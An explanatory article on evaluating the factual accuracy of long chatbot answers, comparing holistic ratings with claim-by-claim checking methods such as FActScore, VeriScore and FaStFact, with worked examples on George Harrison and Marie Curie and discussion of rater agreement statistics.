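# Claim-by-claim checking versus holistic rating of factual accuracy in long answers

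## Two ways of judging whether a long answer is accurate

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often answer a question with several paragraphs. These can contain dozens of factual statements, some true and some false. People can judge the accuracy of such an answer in two ways. In *holistic rating*, a person (or another language model) reads the whole answer and gives it one judgment. In *claim-by-claim checking*, someone splits the answer into single statements and compares each one with a source, such as an encyclopedia or a medical guideline.

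Here is a short made-up answer to the question of who George Harrison was:

> George Harrison, born in February 1943, was an English musician and the bass guitarist of the Beatles. His first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, came out in November 1970. He also produced films. He died in November 2001.

A holistic rater might give a long answer 4 out of 5, or prefer it to a second answer that reads less smoothly. The score does not show which statement led the rater to take off a point, or whether the reason was accuracy at all. Some scales cover only accuracy, but they still produce one number for the whole text. For example, Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had raters place chatbots' medical answers on a three-point scale, with the middle point for answers that are mostly accurate but contain some errors.

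A claim checker returns a list. Each line holds one *atomic claim*, a short statement carrying a single piece of information that can be true or false on its own. Suppose the checker works from the Wikipedia paragraph on Harrison that Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, use as an example:

| Atomic claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| George Harrison was born in February 1943. | Supported |
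| George Harrison was an English musician. | Supported |
| George Harrison was the bass guitarist of the Beatles. | Wrong (lead guitarist) |
| George Harrison's first solo album was *Wonderwall Music*. | Supported |
| *Wonderwall Music* came out in November 1970. | Wrong (November 1968) |
| George Harrison produced films. | Supported |
| George Harrison died in November 2001. | Supported |

A Beatles fan would catch the guitar error with either method. The wrong album date looks plausible, so most readers will find the mistake only if they look it up. The claim checker has to look up the date, but the holistic rater usually does not.

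### Why the choice matters

People's holistic judgments shape much of how language models are developed. Arena, a public website, shows visitors two anonymous answers side by side and asks which is better. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that visitors have made more than 10 million comparisons, and that the company has reached $100 million in annualised revenue by selling developers and other businesses detailed analyses of these judgments. The company, then called LMArena, said earlier that votes had already changed how developers train their models, and that it shares some of the data with them.

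Preferences between pairs of answers are essential both to evaluation and to post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* that the reason for a preference is generally unknown, perhaps even to the person who expressed it. This matters for accuracy because training on ratings pushes a model towards whatever raters reward. If a rater does not notice that an answer gives the year as 1970 instead of 1968, the rating includes no penalty for the error.

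By 2023, a single overall score had become the usual way to evaluate models on open-ended tasks, and developers increasingly trained on it too. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to rate 900 outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group marked the same outputs for ten kinds of error, and the researchers then estimated how much each kind lowered the first group's scores. Refusing to answer lowered scores most, while factual errors lowered them much less.

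That result could mean that raters tolerated the errors or that they never saw them. A further experiment in the same paper suggests that overlooking errors is at least part of the explanation. The researchers instructed models to write in a more assertive or a more cautious tone, and carefully checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves. Crowdworkers reported too few factual errors, especially in the assertive text. Their explicit task was to mark errors, although they gave one yes-or-no verdict on factuality for each whole output.

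Citations tell readers where to check a claim. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes between answers from models that search the web. For roughly 800 conversations, they had a language model split the answers into claims and compare each claim with the page cited for it. Answers with more supporting citations tended to win more votes, and so did answers with more citations to irrelevant pages, by almost as much (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27 in the statistical model of the votes). Citations to pages that contradicted the claim had no significant effect either way.

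The analysis is correlational, so something else about heavily cited answers may have attracted the votes. In contrast, Hou and colleagues found that 102 researchers, judging 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, preferred fewer citations overall but more varied sources. Still, the Search Arena votes show no sign that voters penalized a mismatch between a claim and its cited page, which they could have found by opening the page.

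### Measuring the answer and measuring the judge

*Factual precision* is the share of an answer's claims that the chosen sources support. The Harrison answer has 5 supported claims out of 7, or about 71%. *Coverage*, which many papers call factual recall, is the share of the facts an answer should include that it does include. If an editor lists ten facts that a short biography of Harrison should include and the answer has four of them, its coverage is 40%. A model can raise its precision by making fewer claims, but this can lower its coverage. For example, the answer "George Harrison was English" has 100% precision but tells the reader very little.

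Both of those numbers describe the answer, while the *detection rate* describes the person or program judging it. It is the share of real errors that the rater or checker flags. A rater who flags the bass guitar but misses the album date has a detection rate of 50%. A *false alarm* is a correct claim that the rater marks as wrong or unsupported. For example, a rater who has never heard of Harrison's film work might flag the sentence about it. Instead of counting false alarms, many papers report the share of flags that are correct and, confusingly, also call this "precision".

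*Agreement* is how often raters give the same verdict. If two people differ only over the film claim, they agree on 6 of 7 claims, or 86%. *Adjudication* is a second review that settles such a dispute, in which a third person reads both raters' reasons, looks up Harrison's film credits and decides.

### Why agreement does not show that verdicts are correct

Raw agreement overstates raters' reliability when nearly all the verdicts are the same. Artstein and Poesio's 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, gives an example that applies easily to claims. Suppose two raters each approve 95% of claims and flag the other 5% at random, without reading any of them. They will both approve 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of claims and both flag 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so they will agree on 90.5%. If two raters who read the claims agreed on 90%, their agreement would be slightly below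 this chance level.

Chance-corrected measures subtract this free agreement. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In another of the survey's examples, two people sort 100 utterances into two categories and agree on 70. Given how often each person uses each category, chance alone would produce agreement on 54, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can handle more than two raters, and on a rating scale it can treat a 4 against a 5 as a milder disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

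Correcting for chance agreement makes a large difference. Cecil and Freedman had their raters reread the medical answers and mark whether each section contained an error. Pairs of raters agreed about 85% of the time, but alpha was only about 0.15. In nearly all the cases where they agreed, neither rater had found an error. Raters flagged about one section in ten, and at that rate two people flagging at random would agree about 82% of the time. When at least one rater in a pair flagged a section, both did only 13% of the time.

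A high alpha would not have shown that the ratings were correct either. Artstein and Poesio write that good agreement "cannot ensure validity", because two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. Two raters of the Harrison answer could both flag the bass guitar and both wrongly believe that *Wonderwall Music* came out in 1970. They would agree on all seven claims and have a perfect kappa of 1, but each would have missed half of the errors.

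To check whether raters' verdicts are correct, researchers need a source, an adjudicator, or errors they planted themselves. Cecil and Freedman used medical experts and fact-checkers as adjudicators, who mainly reviewed sections where raters had disagreed or where OpenAI's GPT-5 had reported an error that the raters had not. Measured against the adjudicated verdicts, an individual first-pass rater caught only about 20% of the errors. When these raters did flag something, the adjudicators upheld it 75% to 87% of the time. Missed errors were therefore a much larger problem than false alarms, and the 85% agreement did not reveal this.

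Adjudicated verdicts can vary between reviewers, so a detection rate measured against them depends on who did the adjudicating. When two medical experts reviewed the same section, they disagreed 19% of the time, and pairs of fact-checkers disagreed 33% of the time.

### From content units to atomic facts

Summarization researchers were splitting texts into small pieces long before chatbots became common. In 2004 Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced the Pyramid method, which starts from several human-written summaries of the same text. Annotators identify "content units", pieces of meaning usually no longer than a clause, and a new summary earns more credit for units that more of the human writers included. The method measured whether a summary contained the important content, which is closer to coverage than to accuracy.

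For a while, work on accuracy used stricter and coarser tests. Rashkin and colleagues proposed a two-step test for text meant to be based on a given source. Raters first read the output without the source and say whether they can understand everything in it. If they can, they see the source and say whether it fully supports all of the information, yes or no. One unsupported phrase makes the whole output fail. Rashkin and colleagues chose this form partly because yes-or-no questions are simpler for raters, and they acknowledged that some uses would need a finer measure.

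The loss is small for a one-sentence reply but severe for a long answer, because the Harrison answer and an answer with all seven claims wrong both fail. Longer answers are also more likely to fail even when each claim is equally reliable. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with 35 claims passes only about one time in six.

Claim checking still uses one part of this test. Before judging a reply such as "he was 25 years old", a rater has to work out from the conversation that it means George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. Claim checkers now often write down that fuller version, a step called *decontextualisation*, so that whoever checks the claim does not need the surrounding text.

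In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced atomic facts as the unit for judging long chatbot answers. They scored biographies by the share of atomic facts that Wikipedia supports, partly because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. They took the idea from content units, which date from 2004, but used it to measure factual precision, not coverage.

Between 2018 and 2022, few researchers who asked people to judge long texts split the texts up. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers from those years on summaries averaging at least 150 words. Only 44 had people rate the long summaries. In 37 of those 44, raters judged the whole text at once, scoring it on a scale in 24 papers and choosing between two summaries in 13. Six papers had raters judge smaller units such as sentences, and one tested the summaries in some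 other task.

The survey also found little evidence for judging the quality of these ratings. Of the 44 papers, 33 used more than one rater per summary, but only 12 reported how well the raters agreed, and just 2 released the raw judgments. Twenty papers described rating long summaries as difficult, slow or expensive. Krishna and colleagues then showed that raters' scores vary less when they judge clause by clause, though this agreement doesn't establish that their judgments are correct.

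Anyone choosing between the two methods needs to know how many errors holistic raters miss that a claim checker would catch. They also need to know how much more work claim checking takes, since an answer with 35 claims needs 35 verdicts instead of one, and somebody has to find the evidence for each. Finally, they need to know whether claim checking still works on expert-level text, where the checker may know less about the subject than the answer seems to require. Even the medical experts who adjudicated for Cecil and Freedman said in 12% of their judgments that they would need to do more research before deciding.

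## How claim-by-claim checking works

Suppose someone asks a chatbot who Marie Curie was and gets this made-up answer:

> Few scientists deserve their fame more than Marie Curie. Born in Warsaw in 1867, she married Pierre Curie, discovered polonium and radium with him, and won her second Nobel Prize in 1910.

The only factual error is the last date, since Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1911. To find it, a claim checker chooses a unit, extracts the claims, rewrites them so that each makes sense alone, drops what nobody can check, looks for evidence, gives a verdict on each claim and combines the verdicts. Some checkers merge steps or change their order, and either a person or a language model can do each one. The Curie answer might yield six claims:

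1. Marie Curie was born in Warsaw.
2. Marie Curie was born in 1867.
3. Marie Curie married Pierre Curie.
4. Marie Curie discovered polonium with Pierre Curie.
5. Marie Curie discovered radium with Pierre Curie.
6. Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1910.

### Choosing the unit

The size of the unit changes the score. If the unit is a sentence, the whole Curie sentence fails because one date is wrong. If the unit is a clause, the score is 75%, because the birth, the marriage and the discoveries pass and the prize fails. The six claims above give 5 out of 6, or 83%. A finer split could also include the true claim "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes", which would give 6 out of 7, or 86%.

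Min and colleagues designed FActScore to check small units, called atomic claims, because a single sentence can mix true and false information. A sentence-level checker must either fail every mixed sentence or add a "partly supported" label, which different raters may apply differently. They counted an average of 4.4 atomic claims per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT.

Deciding where to stop splitting is hard. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". This splits naturally into one claim per state, but it could be split further, down to "California exists". Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, set four conditions for an atomic claim: it loses meaning if split further, it keeps enough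 information to match the original, it is worth checking, and it makes sense without context. Their annotators found only about two such claims per factual sentence in Chinese answers. Biographies are unusually dense with facts, which may partly explain why they yield more claims per sentence, but claim counts from different papers are not directly comparable.

VeriScore, a checker that Song, Kim and Iyyer introduced in *VERISCORE* (2024), uses larger claims, each describing a single event or state with any details of time and place that help identify it. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" would be one claim. This suits text that makes complicated assertions. Their example is that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct, which loses its meaning if split. The drawback is that one wrong detail makes the whole claim fail.

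### Extracting the claims

Language models now do most of the splitting of answers into claims. In the 2023 FActScore study, InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, proposed the claims and human annotators corrected them. The annotators merged claims in 34% of cases and split them further in 18%, so they more often found the model's claims too fine than too coarse.

FActScore extracts claims from one sentence at a time. VeriScore does too, but it also uses up to three sentences before and one after as context, which helps with pronouns. Both can list the same claim twice if an answer makes a point in its introduction and repeats it later. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) therefore process many sentences together in *FaStfact*. They tested chunks ranging from one sentence to the entire answer, and got closest to human annotators' claim counts with chunks of 28 sentences or more.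 Their checker's count differed from the annotators' by an average of 3.4 claims per answer, compared with 7.3 for VeriScore and 14.3 for SAFE, an earlier checker that splits text in much the same way as FActScore.

Larger chunks also mean fewer calls to a model. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that VeriScore needs 60 calls to check an average answer of 14 sentences: 14 to extract claims, then a search and a verdict for each of the 23 claims extracted.

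### Making each claim stand alone

"She won her second Nobel Prize in 1910" is useless as a search query because it doesn't identify who "she" is. FActScore does not replace pronouns, which is tolerable when the checker already has the name of the biography's subject but a serious problem outside biographies. SAFE rewrites each claim in a separate step to make it self-contained, while VeriScore does this as it extracts the claims.

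Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's extraction method, also checks whether the missing context can be recovered. For example, "They will update the policy next year" doesn't specify who "they" are, which policy it is or which year. If the question and the surrounding text settle this, a language model rewrites the sentence. If readers would probably disagree about the meaning, Claimify drops the entire sentence, including any clear parts. It puts additions that the text only implied in square brackets so that readers can see which words are inferred.

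Metropolitansky and Larson argue that a claim has enough context if adding more wouldn't change the verdict, and that asking people whether a claim looks complete is unreliable. In one of their examples, John Smith defends government regulations on a podcast about electric vehicles. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a checker might find that he opposes regulating AI and mark it false. Vague wording doesn't affect the verdict on a claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount in 2000, because that can only be the US Supreme Court.

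Metropolitansky and Larson tested this by having a language model write the fullest possible version of a claim. A checker then searches for evidence on both versions and compares the verdicts. They used claims that four methods had extracted from Microsoft Copilot's answers. With Google as the search engine, the two verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13% of claims, depending on the method. Claimify did best by a small margin. For another 8% to 10% of claims, the checker approved both versions, but the evidence for the short version did not support the full one. For example, a method might shorten a sentence calling Stephen Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies to "Miller has been described as an architect", and a checker could approve that claim using evidence about John Miller, who designs buildings.

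### Dropping what nobody can check

The first sentence of the Curie answer is an opinion, so it should not affect an accuracy score. FActScore has no filter for opinions because it was designed for biographies, which contain few of them. VeriScore's splitter leaves out opinions, advice and fiction. In a test by Song and colleagues, it extracted about two verifiable claims per sentence from biographies and 0.03 per sentence from short stories. Three raters compared its lists with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time. They were looking for the list with the least uncheckable content, which is what VeriScore is designed to produce.

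A strict filter also throws out real claims. Metropolitansky and Larson had people mark which sentences in the Copilot answers contained a factual claim, and then ran several extraction methods on them:

| Method | Factual sentences from which it extracted a claim | Non-factual sentences from which it extracted a claim |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 99.5% | 93.5% |
| Claimify | 93.9% | 11.7% |
| VeriScore | 67.8% | 2.1% |

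VeriScore skipped about a third of the sentences it should have checked, so it would miss any errors in them. Claimify has the best balance, though its own developers ran the comparison and used only one set of answers.

In the FActScore study, annotators could mark a claim "irrelevant" if it had nothing to do with the person in question or merely elaborated on an earlier unsupported claim. For example, if an answer invented an appearance in a television show, the claim "it is a TV show" would be true but irrelevant. The published scores count irrelevant claims in the total, so each one lowers the score as much as an error does. The effect is large for Perplexity, a search-based chatbot that often copied irrelevant search results. It scored 71.5%, but based on the study's percentages it would score about 85% without the irrelevant claims.

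### Finding evidence

FActScore defines accuracy relative to a source that users trust, such as Wikipedia. Its automatic version checks a biography only against the subject's Wikipedia page. This keeps the search simple and avoids confusion with namesakes, but a true claim may not appear on that page. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) mention a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly says Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore marks the claim as unsupported because Flaherty's page does not name the director, although the film's own page does.

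Web search gives a checker more sources to draw on. VeriScore sends each claim to Google as a query and reads the titles and short extracts of up to ten results. These often contain too little information to judge the claim. When Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims from such results, the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3%, and were inconclusive for 42%. Wan and colleagues found that the extracts average about 24 words. Their checker, FaStFact, instead downloads the full pages, which average about 7,000 words, and selects the passages closest to the claim.

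Zhao and colleagues' checker looks for a claim in Wikipedia first and searches Google only if Wikipedia does not support it. On 786 claims from biographies, it matched the majority verdict of three people with full internet access 89% of the time. SAFE, which makes five Google searches per claim, matched it 84% of the time, and FActScore 70%.

The easiest source to consult is the language model's own memory. A model could probably settle all six Curie claims without looking anything up. FaStFact's extractor therefore gives a provisional verdict with each claim, and the checker skips the search if that verdict is definite and the model assigns it a high enough probability. The probability threshold is needed because a model can approve too many claims from memory. When Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT to judge claims from its own biographies without any evidence, it approved about 90% of them,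 but human annotators with Wikipedia supported only 58%.

ChatGPT still made mistakes when given Wikipedia passages, mostly because the search hadn't found the right evidence. In a sample of 30 wrong verdicts, 70% were based on passages that contained no direct evidence. ChatGPT had the right passage and misjudged it in only one case.

### Giving a verdict

The simplest scheme has two labels, supported and not supported. VeriScore began with separate labels for contradicted and inconclusive claims, then merged them because contradictions were rare. Merging them doesn't change the score, but the distinction matters to someone who wants to correct the answer. A source that gives 1911 shows how to fix the Curie date, whereas if no source is found, the claim may still be true.

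FaStFact labels each claim as supported, refuted, conflicting evidence, not enough evidence, or unverifiable. The "unverifiable" label is for opinions that the filter missed, and the checker removes them from the total. Having more labels leaves more room for disagreement. FaStFact's exact label matched the human one for 85% of claims, and the match rose to 93% when Wan and colleagues grouped the labels into supported, non-supported and irrelevant.

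AI companies use similar procedures. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes one in which the o3 model lists the relevant claims in an answer. Another instance of o3 then receives the claims in batches of ten, along with the question and the full answer. It searches the web and marks each claim true, false or unsure. Because the checker has the full answer, it can see whom a pronoun such as "she" refers to, so the claims need less rewriting.

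### Combining the verdicts

Five of the six claims in the Curie answer are supported, so its factual precision is 83%. Under an all-or-nothing rule, it scores 0. A holistic rater who noticed the wrong date would probably call the answer "mostly accurate", the middle point on the scale that Cecil and Freedman used. A rater who missed the error would call it accurate.

FActScore uses precision. Let *y* be an answer, *A* the list of atomic claims in it, and *C* the chosen source:

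f(y) = (number of claims in A that C supports) / (number of claims in A)

FActScore of a model = the average of f(y) over all prompts that the model answers

The score is an average over answers rather than claims, so a biography with 10 claims counts as much as one with 60. The average excludes refusals, so a model can raise its score by declining to write about obscure people. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of claims alongside the score.

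The definition rests on three assumptions, and each of them can fail (the two Wikipedia examples come from the paper):

- **Nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim.** Wikipedia titles one page "Gerhard Fischer (inventor)", but the metal detector he patented had been around for decades. Is "Gerhard Fischer is an inventor" supported?
- **All claims matter equally.** Curie's year of birth counts as much as her Nobel Prize.
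- **The source does not contradict itself.** Wikipedia gave two different starting years for Tim Fischer's term as Australia's ambassador to the Holy See.

The second assumption makes the score easy to inflate. Song and colleagues found that SAFE split one sentence into "Longwood House is a place", "Longwood House is a Napoleonic Museum" and two more claims about how good a museum it is. The first claim is trivial, but it still adds a point if it is true.

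### The 2023 study of biographies

To test the method, Min and colleagues asked three models for biographies of 183 people chosen to cover different nationalities and levels of fame. Freelance fact-checkers then compared every claim with Wikipedia. Two people independently labelled a tenth of the biographies.

| Model | Claims per biography | Refused | FActScore | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
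| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 0.5% | 42.5% | 96% |
| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 14.2% | 58.3% | 90% |
| Perplexity | 40.8 | 9.3% | 71.5% | 88% |

These raw agreement rates are higher than chance would produce. Two people who labeled ChatGPT's claims at random, using each of the three labels at its overall rate, would agree about 45% of the time, so the observed 90% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.8. About 70% of the annotators' disagreements involved claims whose support was debatable, and about 20% were plain mistakes.

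Precision fell sharply for less famous people. ChatGPT scored about 80% on the best-known group and 16% on the most obscure. All three models also did worse later in each biography. Min and colleagues suggested that this happens because models put common knowledge first and because early mistakes lead to later ones.

Zhao and colleagues tested the second explanation two years later with GPT-4o. They changed a correct fact in the opening sentence, such as an actor's date of birth, to a false one and let the model continue. The rest of the biography was about as accurate with the change (91.2%) as without it (90.8%). They conclude that the model mostly runs out of things it knows well.

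Newer models score much higher. On the same 183 names, Zhao and colleagues measured GPT-4o at 94.5% when they asked for 100 words and 90.5% when they asked for 500. OpenAI's August 2025 results on FActScore's biography prompts give the share of claims that are wrong. *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* shows 3.7% for GPT-5's reasoning version and 5.6% for GPT-4o, but 24.2% for o3, which is newer than GPT-4o. *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* shows that with web access, the rates fall to 1.0% for the GPT-5 version and 5.7% for o3.

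Part of the rise in scores since 2023 comes from changes in the checkers, not from better models. Newer checkers search beyond Wikipedia, so they find support for more claims. Even with the same source, the choice of checker can move a score by more than 20 points. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rebuilt the FActScore checker with openly available models and ran it on old biographies by GPT-4. The biographies scored 50.1%, compared with 73.1% and 59.9% under the two original versions. But the three checkers ranked ten models almost identically, with only the top two changing places. FActScore is therefore more useful for comparing models under one checker than for measuring how accurate a model is.

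### A good average from bad verdicts

Checking every new model by hand took too long, so Min and colleagues built an automatic estimator. It retrieves five passages from the Wikipedia page of the person the claim is about, then prompts a language model with the passages, the claim and the question "True or False?". One version adds a second test, which hides each word of the claim in turn and measures how well a model that draws on Wikipedia text can restore it. This version marks a claim as true only if it passes both tests, which can correct for prejudice. For instance, the language model labeled the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian as true, probably because of his name, but the second test rejected it because a passage described him as a Canadian architect.

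The researchers compared the estimators with the human verdicts in two ways. One was how close the final score came to the human score. The other was how well each estimator identified the individual unsupported claims, measured by F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. These are the results for ChatGPT's biographies, where the human score was 58.3%:

| Estimator | Estimated score | F1 on unsupported claims |
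|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (a small open model) with both tests | 58.7% | 70.5 |
| ChatGPT with Wikipedia passages | 65.1% | 80.2 |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 45.0 |

The LLaMA version is clearly worse at judging single claims, but it almost exactly reproduces the human score because its wrong approvals and wrong rejections cancel out. Suppose Wikipedia supports 58 of 100 claims. A checker that wrongly approves 12 unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 12 supported ones still produces a score of 58%, even though 24 of its verdicts are wrong. A second checker that wrongly approves 11 and wrongly rejects 4 makes only 15 mistakes but produces a score of 65%. These invented numbers give F1 values close to those in the table.

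Random guessing comes within about 8 points of the human score only because that score is near 50%. The LLaMA version also got close by luck, and it scored Perplexity's biographies nearly 10 points too low. Whether a checker's errors cancel out depends on the mix of true and false claims, so a checker whose errors balanced on the models of 2023 may not be balanced on a model that gets 95% of its claims right.

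Errors can also cancel out across types of text. FaStFact's average score on its benchmark is 0.780, close to the 0.792 from human annotations. However, it scored biographies at 0.68, compared with 0.52 from the annotations, and a set of open-ended answers and essays at 0.77, compared with 0.89. Such errors are tolerable for ranking models, but not for correcting an answer or training a model on individual verdicts.

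### Adding coverage

Precision alone rewards short, safe answers. A popular remedy is *F1 at K*, which comes from SAFE and which VeriScore also uses. Let *S* be the number of supported claims in an answer and *K* the number that would count as complete:

precision = S / (all claims in the answer)

coverage = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1 at K = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

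If 20 of an answer's 25 claims are supported and K is 40, the answer's precision is 0.8 and its coverage is 0.5. F1 at K is then 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.3, or about 0.62. An answer with no supported claims gets 0.

The score depends on K. With K at 20, the same answer scores 0.89. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the tested models' answers to that type of question, so adding another model to the comparison can change an answer's score. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses this score as its main measure, with GPT-5 extracting and checking the claims, but sets K to the median number of supported claims. *ElementCheck* (2026) uses VeriScore, SAFE and FaStFact as baselines for a newer checker.

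F1 at K also counts claims regardless of their importance. A biography of Curie could omit radioactivity and still get full coverage by listing enough of her addresses. Wan and colleagues object that the metric never penalizes padding. If the answer with 25 claims gained 40 trivial but true ones, its precision would rise to 0.92, its coverage to 1 and its score to 0.96.

They replace K with K′, the number of claims that human annotators think a checker should extract from that particular answer, and lower the score if the number of supported claims is above or below it:

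coverage = 2 / (1 + e^(γ × |S − K′|))

Here γ sets how quickly the penalty grows. This deals with duplicate claims, but the score no longer measures coverage in the ordinary sense. Because K′ depends on the answer itself, a very short answer with no errors gets full marks however much it leaves out. Someone also has to annotate every answer to find K′.

### How many answers are free of errors

A reader may care more about whether an answer contains any mistakes than about the share of its claims that are right. The table gives the share of answers that would be free of errors if claims were independent. For answers with 30 claims, each 95% likely to be true, that share is 0.95^30, or about 21%.

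| Chance that each claim is true | 10 claims | 30 claims | 60 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 5% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 55% |

Errors in different claims are only roughly independent. Within a single biography, the assumption of independence is fairly accurate. Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.1 between errors in neighbouring claims and almost none between claims further apart. The assumption fails across biographies because models know much more about some people than others. Suppose a model's claims are 99% reliable in the half of its answers about famous people and 91% reliable in the half about obscure people. The average is still 95%, but about 40% of answers with 30 claims would be free of errors, nearly twice as many as if every claim were 95% reliable.

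The severity of errors matters as well. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives both the share of claims with any error, minor or major, and the share of answers with at least one major error:

| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning version) | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 (fast version) | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
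| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

o3 is very slightly more accurate than GPT-4o when OpenAI counts claims with errors, and slightly less accurate when it counts answers with a major error, but these differences are small enough to be noise. The gap between o3 and the fast version of GPT-5 looks modest by the first measure (12.7% against 9.6%) and nearly twofold by the second (22.0% against 11.6%).

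## Human raters judging the same texts both ways

Researchers test automated checkers against human verdicts, so how people reach those verdicts matters. Several groups have had people rate the same texts both as a whole and part by part. Most measured agreement between raters rather than the correctness of their verdicts.

### A smaller spread between raters

Krishna and colleagues followed their survey with an experiment on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical papers, drawn from collections that average a little over 200 words per summary. For the holistic ratings, three people scored how faithful each whole summary was to its source. For the part-by-part ratings, the researchers split sentences at conjunctions and punctuation, usually into clauses, and three people judged whether each part was faithful. Each rater's score for a summary was the share of parts they judged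 faithful.

The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the three raters' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale:

| Source of the summaries | Whole summaries | Clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with copying restricted | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

In the third row, the researchers stopped the models from copying six-word strings from the paper, so the models had to paraphrase more. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order. For example, human-written summaries of the stories came first with either method.

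Researchers often test automatic metrics by their correlation with human scores, and a smaller spread in the human scores makes the estimate of that correlation more precise. On the biomedical papers, the average uncertainty in the correlation fell from 0.35 with whole-summary scores to 0.15 with clause scores.

However, some of the narrowing is arithmetic, because an average of many yes-or-no verdicts varies little even if the verdicts are worthless. If raters approved 80% of clauses at random, without reading them, their scores for a summary with 20 clauses (roughly the number expected in 200 words) would have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 9 points, which is close to the real raters' result.

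The five-point scale for whole summaries of biomedical papers has the opposite problem of being too coarse to show small differences. If its points correspond to 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, three ratings that differ by only one step, such as 75, 75 and 100, have a standard deviation of about 12 points.

In a separate test, Krishna and colleagues planted errors in 50 clauses from story summaries and mixed them with 50 unchanged ones. Raters judged 93% of these clauses correctly, so the clause raters in the actual study were not guessing. But nobody was tested on whole summaries, so we can't conclude from this result that holistic raters would have done worse.

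Another weakness of the comparison on the stories is that different people supplied the two sets of ratings, because Krishna and colleagues reused whole-summary scores from an earlier study. The clause raters also saw highlighted source passages that might be relevant, but this probably mattered little, because highlighting didn't improve accuracy in the planted-error test.

### Atomic content units

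Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, drew all their raters from one pool of crowdworkers. The researchers measured coverage, which is how much of a human-written reference summary of a news article also appears in a model's summary. They split the reference into *atomic content units*, each with one fact and the minimum context needed to understand it. For instance, "The mayor resigned on Friday after a bribery inquiry" might yield three units: that the mayor resigned, that this happened on Friday, and that it followed a bribery inquiry.

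The researchers wrote the units themselves. Crowdworkers then decided whether each unit appeared in the model's summary, and the basic score was the share that did. For 100 of the articles, workers from the same pool also gave whole summaries a score from 1 to 5 in three different ways:

| What raters judged | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Content units, combined into a score per summary | 0.76 |
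| Whole summary, without seeing the article | 0.35 |
| Whole summary against the reference | 0.27 |
| Whole summary against the article | 0.22 |

The fairest comparison is between 0.76 and 0.27, because raters compared the summary with the reference in both methods. Averaging can't explain the gap, since alpha was also 0.75 when raters' verdicts were compared unit by unit. This is better evidence than LongEval's that people agree more when they judge small pieces, but the summaries were only about 55 to 78 words long and the raters were not checking facts.

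The workers also all worked from the same list of units, so unlike claim checkers starting from scratch, they could not disagree about what to check. *QAPyramid* (2024) criticizes the method because the people who write units include different content and make the units different sizes, which makes the results harder to reproduce. Liu and colleagues accept that writing units is partly subjective, but argue that this should not favor any system because every summary is checked against the same list.

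### Physicians rating answers to patients

Raters can check a summary against its source, but judging medical advice also takes expertise. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), whose method was called LongQAEval in an earlier version of the paper, used six physicians as raters. The researchers collected three answers to each of 100 questions that real patients had asked on a health platform: one from physicians, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1, a large open model.

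Two groups of three physicians each rated 150 of the 300 answers. Every physician rated the same answers both ways, alternating between batches of whole answers and batches of single sentences. This design is stronger than LongEval's because the raters, texts and rating scale were the same for both methods. For the sentence ratings, the researchers picked up to six sentences at random from each answer and highlighted them one at a time, with the rest of the answer still visible. Three-quarters of the answers had fewer than eight sentences, so the physicians usually judged most of the text.

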